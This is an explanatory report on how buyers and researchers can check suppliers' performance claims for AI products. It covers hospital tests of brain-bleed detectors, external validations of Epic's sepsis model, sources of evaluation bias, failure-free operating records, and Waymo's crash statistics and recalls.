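Buyers can avoid several of these problems by testing the product themselves. A hospital, for example, would use its own scanners, patients and radiologists, and the supplier would have no say in which scans were used. Outside tests of medical AI often produce different results from the supplier's, so if the hospital's results matched, they would corroborate the supplier's.

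The main objection is size. Suppose the hospital gathers 40 scans with bleeding and accepts the tool if it finds at least 33. These are the chances of passing:

| True detection rate | Chance of passing with 40 bleeds (pass mark 33) | Chance of passing with 400 bleeds (pass mark 345) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | over 99% |
| 80% | 44% | about 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.2% | almost zero |

The small test is very good at catching a tool as weak as the two that found about 60% of bleeds in Stockholm, but poor at distinguishing a tool that finds 90% from one that finds 80%, because the better tool is only about 2.2 times as likely to pass. Even the large Stockholm hospital would need five or six weeks to collect 40 bleeds and nearly a year to collect 400. A small hospital could need years, and the supplier would probably have released a new version by then. Ten similar hospitals could contribute 40 bleeds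 each, although the pooled figure might hide a problem at one with an unusual scanner.

In-house testing also takes skill, because someone has to label the scans correctly, handle the ones that the tool rejects, and set the pass mark before seeing the results. In-house testers see only the tool's outputs, so they can find that it misses bleeds near the skull but not why, and can't predict what else it will miss. The supplier might know that its training data contained few such cases. In-house testing therefore works best alongside the supplier's evidence, with the hospital focusing on what is unusual about its own patients and equipment.

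British defence and security organisations differ in how much AI testing they do themselves. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 interviews with officials and companies, held between August and October 2025. Intelligence agencies do most of their checking themselves, because they adopted AI before there was much of a market for outside testing. Interviewees described the armed forces as having "pockets of excellence" in testing generally but immature methods for AI, and some called outside help "critical". Police forces are mostly at an early stage. They outsourced tests of live facial recognition to the National Physical Laboratory, which passed work on to a private company, so a buyer reading such a result should ask who ran the test.

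Several interviewees were wary of suppliers vouching for their own products, but buyers are often badly placed to check the evidence themselves. Karner and colleagues found that procurement staff may not know what evidence they can request, that some organisations lack realistic places to test, and that people may assume anything the government has bought is already assured. Outside testers often can't see the training data or the secret details of how the system will be used, and no certification scheme shows buyers which testers are competent.

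Karner and colleagues list speed and lower cost to government among the advantages of outside testing, but they attribute these points largely to industry participants, who may have services to sell. Some officials' preference for in-house work could equally reflect habit. One official described an arrangement that avoids relying entirely on either side. The government sets the criteria and thresholds, the supplier builds and tests to them, and the government then validates the system or hires someone to do so. The buyer chooses the test and still benefits from the supplier's knowledge, but must be skilled enough to set sensible thresholds.

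### How many hospitals check

The best figures on buyers come from American hospitals. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) summarises research by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues, based on a 2023 survey answered by 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, for example to estimate which patients might deteriorate. Of those, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy, and 44% had evaluated them for bias, which occurs when a model works worse for some groups of patients. Better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to evaluate them than hospitals that bought theirs.

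Reports of this study gave the impression that more than half of the hospitals did nothing about bias. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, separated hospitals that checked all or most of their models from those that checked only some or a few. Their 2023 figures for "all or most" are almost the same as Nong's totals, so Nong and colleagues probably left out the hospitals that checked fewer. The shares below are of hospitals that used predictive AI, 1,696 in 2023 and 1,587 in 2024:

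| What hospitals evaluated | 2023: all or most models | 2023: some or few | 2024: all or most models | 2024: some or few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 17% | 71% | 11% |
| Bias | 44% | 29% | 57% | 17% |
| Performance after introduction | not asked | not asked | 58% | 20% |

The share of hospitals doing any evaluation hardly changed, but the hospitals that did evaluate became more thorough. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to evaluate models locally. Nong said in Tradeoffs' *Lots of Hospitals Using AI, Few Testing for Bias* (2025) that such hospitals have two bad choices, to use tools they can't validate or to go without the benefits. Contract terms may not help them much either. In Nong's study, 79% of hospitals with predictive models got them from their electronic records supplier, and a small hospital can hardly threaten to replace its records system over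 a missing test report.

A hospital buying an imaging tool, such as one for stroke, probably has more choice of supplier. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed 2,203 responses to the 2025 survey and found that 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret images. Of these, 73% got it only from sources other than their records supplier. Richwine and colleagues don't report on local checking, so the 2024 figures for it are the latest from this survey.

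All these figures are self-reported. The survey went to whoever knew most about health IT, typically the chief information officer, but only 41% of hospitals in 2024 counted IT staff among those accountable for evaluating AI. Many respondents were therefore describing other people's work, and 15% did not know whether their hospital had evaluated accuracy. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. Chang and colleagues adjusted for differences such as size and ownership, but they could not adjust for the possibility that hospitals with good practices were more likely to respond.

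In a Black Book Research poll of 182 hospital leaders in October and November 2025, four in five found suppliers' AI claims difficult to verify without formal governance, according to Advisory Board (2025). Seventy percent had seen at least one AI pilot fail because of weak measures of success, a poor fit with how staff work, or gaps in the data. The median hospital planned to spend 4.2% of its 2026 IT quality or safety budget on governing AI, compared with 2.3% for the median small hospital. Since June 2026, hospitals have also been able to seek a voluntary certificate from the Joint Commission, an American accreditor. Its standards include validating and monitoring AI, according to HIT Consultant (2026).

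Hospitals may do a lot of checking and still find suppliers' claims hard to verify, because evaluations range from year-long trials to a few hours of work in a spreadsheet. In Nong's earlier interviews at 13 academic medical centres, some centres had a standing committee that reviewed every AI tool, while at others one person decided. The published survey figures don't show how many patients a hospital included in its evaluation, whether it set a pass mark, or how often it rejected a product. If hospitals almost never reject a model after evaluating it, either suppliers are offering very good models or the evaluations are too lenient to rule out bad ones.

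## Supplier figures compared with independent tests

Some hospitals and universities have published their tests of commercial medical AI, so readers can compare their results with the suppliers' own. The longest series of these tests covers a tool that predicts sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis.

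### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to more than half of American hospitals, released its sepsis model in 2018. The model gives each patient a risk score, updates it every 15 minutes, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Epic had developed it on data from 405,000 patient encounters and reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

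*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The AUC was only 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. It flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis and 17% of the others, so an alert had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.9.

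Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. It also pointed out that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, although the researchers' threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range. But the threshold can't explain the low AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients regardless of the threshold. Flagging the 183 patients was a real benefit, but staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

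A better explanation is that Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used clinical criteria and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to patients.

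A later study of 77,000 adults at the same health system found that the model's AUC depended heavily on when it made its predictions. The AUC was 0.87 when researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used only those made before anyone ordered a blood culture. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the researchers suspected the model was picking up signs in the records that doctors already thought the patient might have sepsis. A hospital could therefore have measured a high AUC in its own test and still gained almost no early warning.

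Michigan's result is broadly in line with evidence from other hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies of the sepsis model and found an average AUC of 0.65, though results varied greatly between hospitals.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a more flexible kind of model, and each hospital can train it on its own records. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at four American health systems. To compare the systems, they set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they counted:

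| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% |

This time the tests supported Epic's figures. Only Michigan's result was below Epic's range, and the gap was small. The old model, which ran in the background on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and did worse than the new model at every site. The new model still had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so Epic had largely fixed the old model's main weakness.

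Wong and Singh had both worked on the critical 2021 study, so they were unlikely to be biased in Epic's favour. But Epic told the team its figures in an online meeting in February 2025, before they did their analysis that summer. Ideally, a checker wouldn't know the supplier's result beforehand, although standard methods like theirs leave little room to adjust the analysis to match it.

The result also depends on which patients were counted. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour at the hospital and had no blood count yet, because the model's scores are unreliable without one. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count those patients as missed, the share of cases the model caught there falls from 60% to 42%.

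Staff at all four systems could see the alerts, which may have prompted them to order the tests and antibiotics that were later used to classify a patient as having sepsis. This would make the model look more accurate than it was. Sepsis rates did not change after the new version was introduced, so the effect was probably small.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by hiding the scores from clinicians. They ran the new version on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham group and compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under a definition based on federal quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. A supplier could therefore advertise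 a higher AUC than a critic reports for the same scores, with both figures accurate.

The choice of patients made an even larger difference. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home without being admitted, and only 0.3% of them had sepsis. Ranking a patient with a sprained ankle below one with pneumonia counts in a model's favor, although doctors can do that without help. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was only 0.75.

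Comparing the old model's 0.63 in 2021 directly with the new model's results in 2026 would be misleading, because the 2021 study covered only admitted patients and the 2026 study included emergency visits. Comparing the two versions on the same patients in 2026 is fairer, and the new one still performs clearly better.

Another Epic product, a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly, performed about as well as Epic had originally reported. In the same meta-analysis, the model's average AUC across five studies was 0.70, compared with Epic's figure of 0.73. Three of the five studies had serious risks of bias, so this is weaker evidence than the sepsis re-test.

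### Scans and images from other hospitals

Imaging AI usually does somewhat worse outside the setting where its makers developed it. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) combined studies of tools that find bleeding in or around the brain. Commercial tools found about 95% of bleeds in controlled tests and about 87% in real use. The drop was larger, about 13 percentage points, for bleeds between the skull and the brain's outer membrane. Averages like these can mix different products and hospitals, so they are a rough guide to how much worse any one product will do in real use.

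*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of work from 2022 to 2025, found only six eligible studies that tested the same system on both internal and external data. All six used past records, and performance generally held up poorly on the external data.

Performance can also improve in external tests. *Bowel preparation assessment using artificial intelligence* reviews systems that judge whether a patient's bowel is clean enough for a colonoscopy. It cites an average drop of 6% when researchers test radiology AI externally, but in the four bowel studies that reported both internal and external accuracy, the average rose from 84% to 93%. Clearer images in the external data could produce such a rise, so a good external result may also come from an easy test.

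Aidoc's brain-bleed software found 90% of bleeds in Stockholm. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* summarises an earlier study by Savage and colleagues, in which the software found 88% of bleeds in 9,954 scans from another hospital. Neither hospital's scans came from the supplier, so the agreement is good evidence that the software works beyond its development data. It doesn't show that patients benefit, and in the earlier study, radiologists who used the software were not clearly more accurate or faster.

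### How much published evidence comes from outsiders

Buyers who look for independent tests of a particular product often find none. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for peer-reviewed studies of 100 radiology products cleared for sale in Europe and found none for 64 of them. Makers must give clinical evidence to obtain the European safety mark, but this evidence isn't public.

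In an update with the same main title, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) found published evidence for 66% of 173 products by March 2023. Among the 85 products in both reviews, the share with evidence rose from 39% to 81%, so the improvement did not come only from new products.

The share of papers with no ties to the supplier was 49% in the first review and 45% among the newer papers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Antonissen and colleagues judged independence from each paper's authors, funding and declared interests, so a paper can count as independent even if the supplier provided the scans or ran the software, as the suppliers did in Stockholm.

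Most papers also address a narrow question. Only about a quarter of the newer ones looked beyond accuracy and feasibility to doctors' decisions, patients' health or costs. Results for patients' health are rarer still. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, a 2026 analysis of American devices, found only those three, but it relied on public registers and may have missed manufacturers' unpublished tests.

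### Recalls and missing clinical studies

Recalls give a cruder indication of whether testing before sale matters. Nearly all AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which doesn't require the maker to run a prospective study on patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled. Those devices had 182 recall events, 43% of them within a year of clearance. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance.

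A newer analysis makes the link between lacking a clinical study and being recalled look weaker. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices. Companies recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But they recalled 12.1% of devices that included hardware and 2.1% of standalone software, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

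Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and other differences using a statistical model. For a typical radiology device with its own hardware and no earlier safety reports, the estimated risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. Both estimates are very uncertain. Ren and colleagues still describe missing study information as a significant risk factor, partly because they required only an 80% probability that a factor raised the risk.

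The two analyses don't corroborate each other much, because both used the American regulator's list of AI devices and its recall records. Recalls are also a poor measure of accuracy, because a company recalls a product only after someone notices a fault. An inaccurate device that nobody checks after purchase may never be recalled.

### Finding the cause of a gap

When an outside result is worse than the supplier's, the supplier may have exaggerated, but there are several other possible explanations. Researchers can often distinguish them by changing one part of the test at a time:

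| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| Different patients | Compare results for the same type of patient, such as those admitted from the emergency department |
| Different definition of the outcome | Compare the same predictions with both definitions |
| Threshold chosen after the results were known | Fix the threshold in advance, and also compare AUC |
| Answers leaking into the test | Test on new patients, using only data recorded before doctors acted |
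| Selective publication | Compare the published tests with a register of all tests begun |
| Error by the outside tester | Let the supplier check the data and settings, but not control the analysis |

The Michigan researchers used this approach when they changed only the timing of the predictions, and Dutta and colleagues used it when they changed only the definition of sepsis.

Definitions can matter just as much in imaging. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) compared two products that read chest X-rays, using CT scans of the same patients as the reference standard. The CT scans showed 783 lung nodules, but the researchers judged that 588 of them were not visible on the X-rays, mostly because they were too small, and left them out when calculating detection rates. A product that found 80% of the 195 visible nodules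 and none of the others would have a detection rate of 80% by this method, but only about 20% if all the nodules were counted. The 80% figure is fair to the software, which can't find what the X-ray doesn't show, but a patient who wants to know whether a clear result rules out a nodule needs the 20% figure.

Results can mislead when the threshold is chosen after the outcomes are known. In the four-system sepsis study, the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. The researchers could find these thresholds because they already knew which patients had sepsis. A hospital has to choose its threshold beforehand, and if Michigan had used Emory's, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

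Leakage can happen when the model receives information that gives away the answer, such as an order for antibiotics, or when the same patients appear in both the training and test data. Dutta and colleagues ruled out this overlap by training the model on patients from early 2023 and testing it on different patients from 2024.

Selective publication can inflate a supplier's figure even if every test is run honestly. Suppose a tool finds 85% of bleeds, and the supplier tests it on 100 bleeds at each of ten hospitals. The best of the ten results will typically be about 90% by chance alone. If the supplier publishes only that one, a careful outside test will probably give a lower figure. A buyer can't detect this from the published paper and has to ask how many tests the supplier ran.

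The outside tester can also make mistakes, such as testing an old version of the system or using the wrong settings. The supplier is most likely to notice, but it also has the most to gain from changing the result. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a sensible compromise from a Scottish study. The supplier had no access to the computer workspace where the health service and university researchers did their analysis, but it could check the accuracy of the results in a separate workspace.

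### When only the disease frequency changes

A product can have the same detection rate and the same false alarm rate in two hospitals and still give staff very different experiences. Suppose the stroke tool flags 90% of scans with bleeding and wrongly flags 1% of scans without it. For every 10,000 scans, the results depend on how common bleeding is:

| Scans with bleeding | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
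|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a supplier's archive) | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 5% (a busy emergency department) | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 1% (a clinic with mostly mild cases) | 90 | 99 | 48% |

Suppliers often test on archives with many positive cases, because otherwise they would need an enormous number of scans. If a supplier reports that 99% of alarms are correct and a hospital finds that half are false, both can be right without the tool having got worse, because positive cases are rarer among the hospital's patients. The hospital should ask for the detection rate and false alarm rate, then calculate the share of correct alarms for its own patients.

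In the sepsis re-test, the model gave false alarms for 4% of patients without sepsis at MetroHealth and 6% at Emory, at the thresholds the researchers chose. Yet only 20% of MetroHealth's alarms were correct, compared with 25% of Emory's, because sepsis was about half as common at MetroHealth.

The calculation assumes that the two rates stay the same, but they may not. A clinic with mild cases probably sees smaller bleeds, which are harder to find, so the tool's detection rate could fall as well.

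### When the results match

If an outside test on new patients gives the same figure as the supplier's, the supplier probably didn't invent the result, publish only a lucky one, or test the model on patients whose data was used to train it. But the match doesn't rule out errors that affect both tests in the same way.

Epic trained the second version of its sepsis model to predict Sepsis-3, the same definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used to evaluate it. In both studies of the new version, a patient could count as a Sepsis-3 case only if doctors had ordered cultures or given antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis doctors never suspected therefore counted as healthy, and a low score from the model counted as correct. The good results are strong evidence that the model can identify patients whom doctors will later treat for sepsis, but much weaker evidence that it can find the patients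 doctors would miss, whom a warning would help most.

The two tests of Aidoc's software have a similar weakness. Savage and colleagues accepted a scan's result as true whenever the software and the radiologist agreed, and had experts review only the disagreements. Suppose 100 of a hospital's scans show a bleed, the software finds 85 of them, and the radiologist also misses six of the other 15. Those six scans count as clear, so the software appears to have found 85 of 94 bleeds, or 90%, instead of 85%. A second hospital using the same method could also get 90%, and the two results would match even though both were too high.

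Any bleeds hidden among the 3,517 unflagged scans in Stockholm would inflate the results there too. Järlevi and colleagues think important missed bleeds are unlikely, but suggest that an expert panel could check. The panel would need to read many scans. If it read 300 at random and found no bleeds, the 3,517 could still plausibly include about 35, which would lower the best tool's detection rate from 90% to 75%. If it read 1,000 at random and found none, there could plausibly be up to about ten, and the rate would be at least 85%.

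## What operating data can and cannot show

The estimates of how many bleeds could remain in Stockholm's unflagged scans use a simple rule about failure-free records that also applies to products in service. Operating data, the records from systems in real use, avoids two weaknesses of tests because the patients or roads are the real ones and the supplier doesn't pick the cases. But a clean record has to be very long to support a claim about rare harm, and it is weak evidence unless somebody would have noticed any failures.

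### How far a clean record goes

If a system fails at random, at an average rate of r per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without failing is e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so if the true rate were 3/n or higher, a clean record of n miles would occur at most one time in twenty. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper limit on the rate. Here n is the exposure, the amount of use that the record covers, which can be measured in hours, scans or patients instead of miles.

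*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* puts the American road death rate at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles (*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, 2026). At 1.25, a company would need 240 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars' rate was below the human average. Each death raises the requirement:

| Deaths in the record | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.25 per 100 million |
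|---|---|
| 0 | 240 million |
| 1 | 380 million |
| 2 | 504 million |
| 5 | 841 million |

Showing that a self-driving system is slightly safer than human drivers takes far more driving than showing that it is much safer. If the system's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, a company would have to drive between 5 and 6 billion miles for an even chance of demonstrating the difference.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, about 100 million of them in the previous six months. At that pace, reaching 5.5 billion miles would take another 26 years, though the fleet is growing. Waymo acknowledges on its public safety data page that it hasn't driven enough miles to test a claim about deaths in its cities, and it doesn't report deaths as a separate category.

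### "Proven in use"

Engineers sometimes argue that a component can be reused because it has worked well elsewhere. The safety standard IEC 61508 calls this argument "proven in use". According to *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on assessing safety software, nearly 500,000 hours without failure are needed for 99% confidence that a component fails less than once in 100,000 hours. That failure rate corresponds to the lowest reliability the standard recognises for critical hardware.

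Operating hours count only if the software did not change, the new use presents the same mix of inputs as the old, and someone would have detected every failure. According to the chapter, these conditions are so strenuous that the standard's guidance is "all but inapplicable" to most software. The chapter also rejects the compromise of accepting a roughly similar use with slightly less confidence, because a small change in input can make software behave quite differently.

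A small change in how a component is used can greatly weaken a guarantee based on its operating record. Suppose the record shows that a component fails less than once in 1,000 uses. In a new setting, 99% of uses are of the same kind as before, and 1% are of a kind the record doesn't cover. If nothing is known about the new kind, the component might fail every time it is used that way, so the upper limit on its overall failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 11 in 1,000.

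Frequent updates make the argument even harder for AI. If Waymo released new software every month and counted only the miles driven on the current release, it would have about 17 million miles at its early 2026 pace. Even with no deaths, the upper limit on its death rate would be around 14 times the human rate. Most of the software carries over between updates, so treating each one as a new system is too strict, but someone still has to justify counting the miles driven on earlier releases.

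The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and John Rushby proposed a way to reduce the operating data needed for systems with two channels. A complex channel does the normal work, and a very simple one brings the system to a safe state if the complex one fails. The simple channel could plausibly contain no faults. In the chapter's illustration, the complex channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and the simple one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault. Multiplying these gives 1 in 1,000,000. The assessor then adds 1 in 100,000 for causes that would defeat both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement. These shared causes make up about 90% of the total risk.

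The method suits a reactor that can reach a safe state by shutting down. A safe state is harder to reach for a robotaxi, because stopping may leave it in the middle of a motorway.

### Adding a record to modest confidence

Operating data may need to support only part of a safety claim. When Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the early 1990s, the original target for its main protection software was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. The regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 instead, partly because a simpler hardware system could provide more of the protection. Later testing under representative conditions supported the weaker figure.

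Part of the reasoning seems to have been that people who were fairly confident of a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could safely assume 1 in 1,000. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues examine whether this is valid in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. They ask an assessor for a single statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the system fails less than once in 10,000 demands", and then assume the worst beliefs consistent with it. In this example, those beliefs are a 90% chance that the system fails once in 10,000 demands and a 10% chance that it fails every time.

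With doubt x that a system's failure probability is no higher than y, the chance of failure on the next demand is at most x + y − xy. In the example, that is about 1 in 10. Even 99% confidence in a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 lowers this bound only to about 1 in 100, because the formula assumes the system is certain to fail if the claimed probability is wrong.

A record of successful operation helps because it quickly rules out the worst possibilities. Applying Bayes' rule to the least favourable beliefs that fit the assessor's 90% statement gives these limits:

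| Demands without failure | Highest chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 |
| 100 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 7,200 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 9,600 |

The first 1,000 demands account for most of the reduction in the limit. After that, the limit falls slowly towards 1 in 10,000 and can't go below it, because the assessor never expressed confidence in anything better. The approach still needs representative demands and a reliable way to detect failures, and the assessor must not have used the same record to form the initial 90% confidence.

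### When a record corroborates a claim

Whether a record can corroborate a supplier's claim depends mostly on how people collected it.

| Condition | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Complete recording | A car that loses its connection in a crash sends no report |
| Known exposure | Ten crashes could mean one per million miles or one per thousand |
| Fair comparison group | Robotaxis in mild weather look safe beside people driving on ice |
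| Same software and conditions | The good record belongs to a release that nobody uses any more |
| Outcomes defined in advance | The supplier reports whichever type of crash gives the best result |
| A record the supplier cannot edit alone | An embarrassing event disappears, or shrinks to a vague sentence |

Complete recording has the most direct effect on the likelihood ratio. Suppose a safe system has a 95% chance of a clean record, and an unsafe one is certain to fail at least once. If the record has a 95% chance of capturing that failure, a safe system is 19 times as likely as an unsafe one to have a clean record. If the chance of capturing it is only 50%, the ratio falls to 1.9, however many miles the cars have driven.

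Exposure, such as miles driven, is often less certain than the number of crashes. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) had to estimate the total driverless mileage of all American companies from mileage milestones Waymo had publicized and two estimates of Waymo's share, 49% and 68%. Depending on the share used, the estimated total by the end of 2025 ranged from 250 to 350 million miles, so any crash rate based on it varies by the same factor.

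Because serious harm is rare, companies also count surrogate measures, which are more frequent events that stand in for it, as hard braking does for fatal crashes. An event that happens once every 10,000 miles will occur about 100 times in a million miles, enough to estimate its rate to within 20%. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board could reveal moderate to large differences in minor collisions, which take fewer miles to measure than severe ones.

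A surrogate is useful only if it rises and falls with the harm it stands in for. Over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, police-reported crashes were 55% below the human rate and injury crashes were 80% below, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Using all reported crashes as a surrogate for injuries would therefore have understated the reduction in injuries. A surrogate could also easily overstate safety. If hard braking were the surrogate, a car that ignored doubtful pedestrian detections would look safer because it braked hard less often, even though it would hit more people.

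### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's own researchers produced the most detailed peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Its Waymo crash data come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. Its data on human drivers come from police reports and state mileage data, matched to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations.

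Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers did (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death were 85% less frequent. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common among Waymo's cars.

Waymo has since applied the same methods to all 271.3 million miles. These are its counts of injury crashes for the main crash types:

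| Crash type | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

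Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them. This probably explains why rear-end crashes fell least, since a car can do little about a driver who runs into the back of it. Across all crash types, injury crashes were 82% below the human rate. Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

These differences are too large to be due to chance, so the doubts are about whether the comparison with human drivers is fair. People don't report every crash, so Waymo raises the human injury figures to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. The serious-injury count is less certain because it depends on police reports that Waymo has to request, and Waymo marks a case as "unknown" until the report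 arrives. If ten of these cases proved serious, the reduction would be 78% instead of 95%.

Choosing the wrong unit can also distort the result. The average police-reported crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so human drivers have fewer crashes per mile than crashed vehicles per mile. A robotaxi fleet's record counts each of its own crashed vehicles, so comparing it with human crashes per mile would make the robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

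The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, which is fair for a claim about replacing today's traffic but too lenient for a claim about matching a careful driver in a modern car. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly addressed this with insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than newer human-driven cars. Insurance claims also come from people outside the company, who have a strong incentive to report their losses.

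All these studies rely on Waymo for the mileage. But Waymo would have had to overstate its miles more than fivefold to make an average record look like an 82% reduction, and it publishes its mileage and crash identifiers so that others can repeat the analysis. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across every company that files reports, which doesn't require mileage. Its results agree with the other studies for intersection and single-vehicle crashes. It can't confirm the overall reduction, because a fleet could have a better mix of crash types and still crash more often.

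Critics have a stronger case when they object to how far people generalize the findings. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call the data incomplete, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. The benchmarks cover surface streets in cities with little snow, so they cannot support a claim about freeways, where Waymo's cars have since entered closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over that fault and a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

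Waymo also pools data from all its software releases. It defends this by pointing out that researchers routinely pool different makers' emergency braking systems to estimate the overall benefit of the technology. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether robotaxis have reduced injuries so far, but it is much weaker support for the claim that the next release is safe. In August 2025, one release introduced a fault that did not show up in the crash figures.

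### The school buses in Austin

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop sign is folded out from the side. Waymo designed its cars to avoid holding up buses, and after the August release some of them stopped, then drove on because their software classified them as blocking the bus. Waymo reported the fault to NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its own monitoring had detected the first known case on 22 September. Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and reported 12 citations and no collisions.

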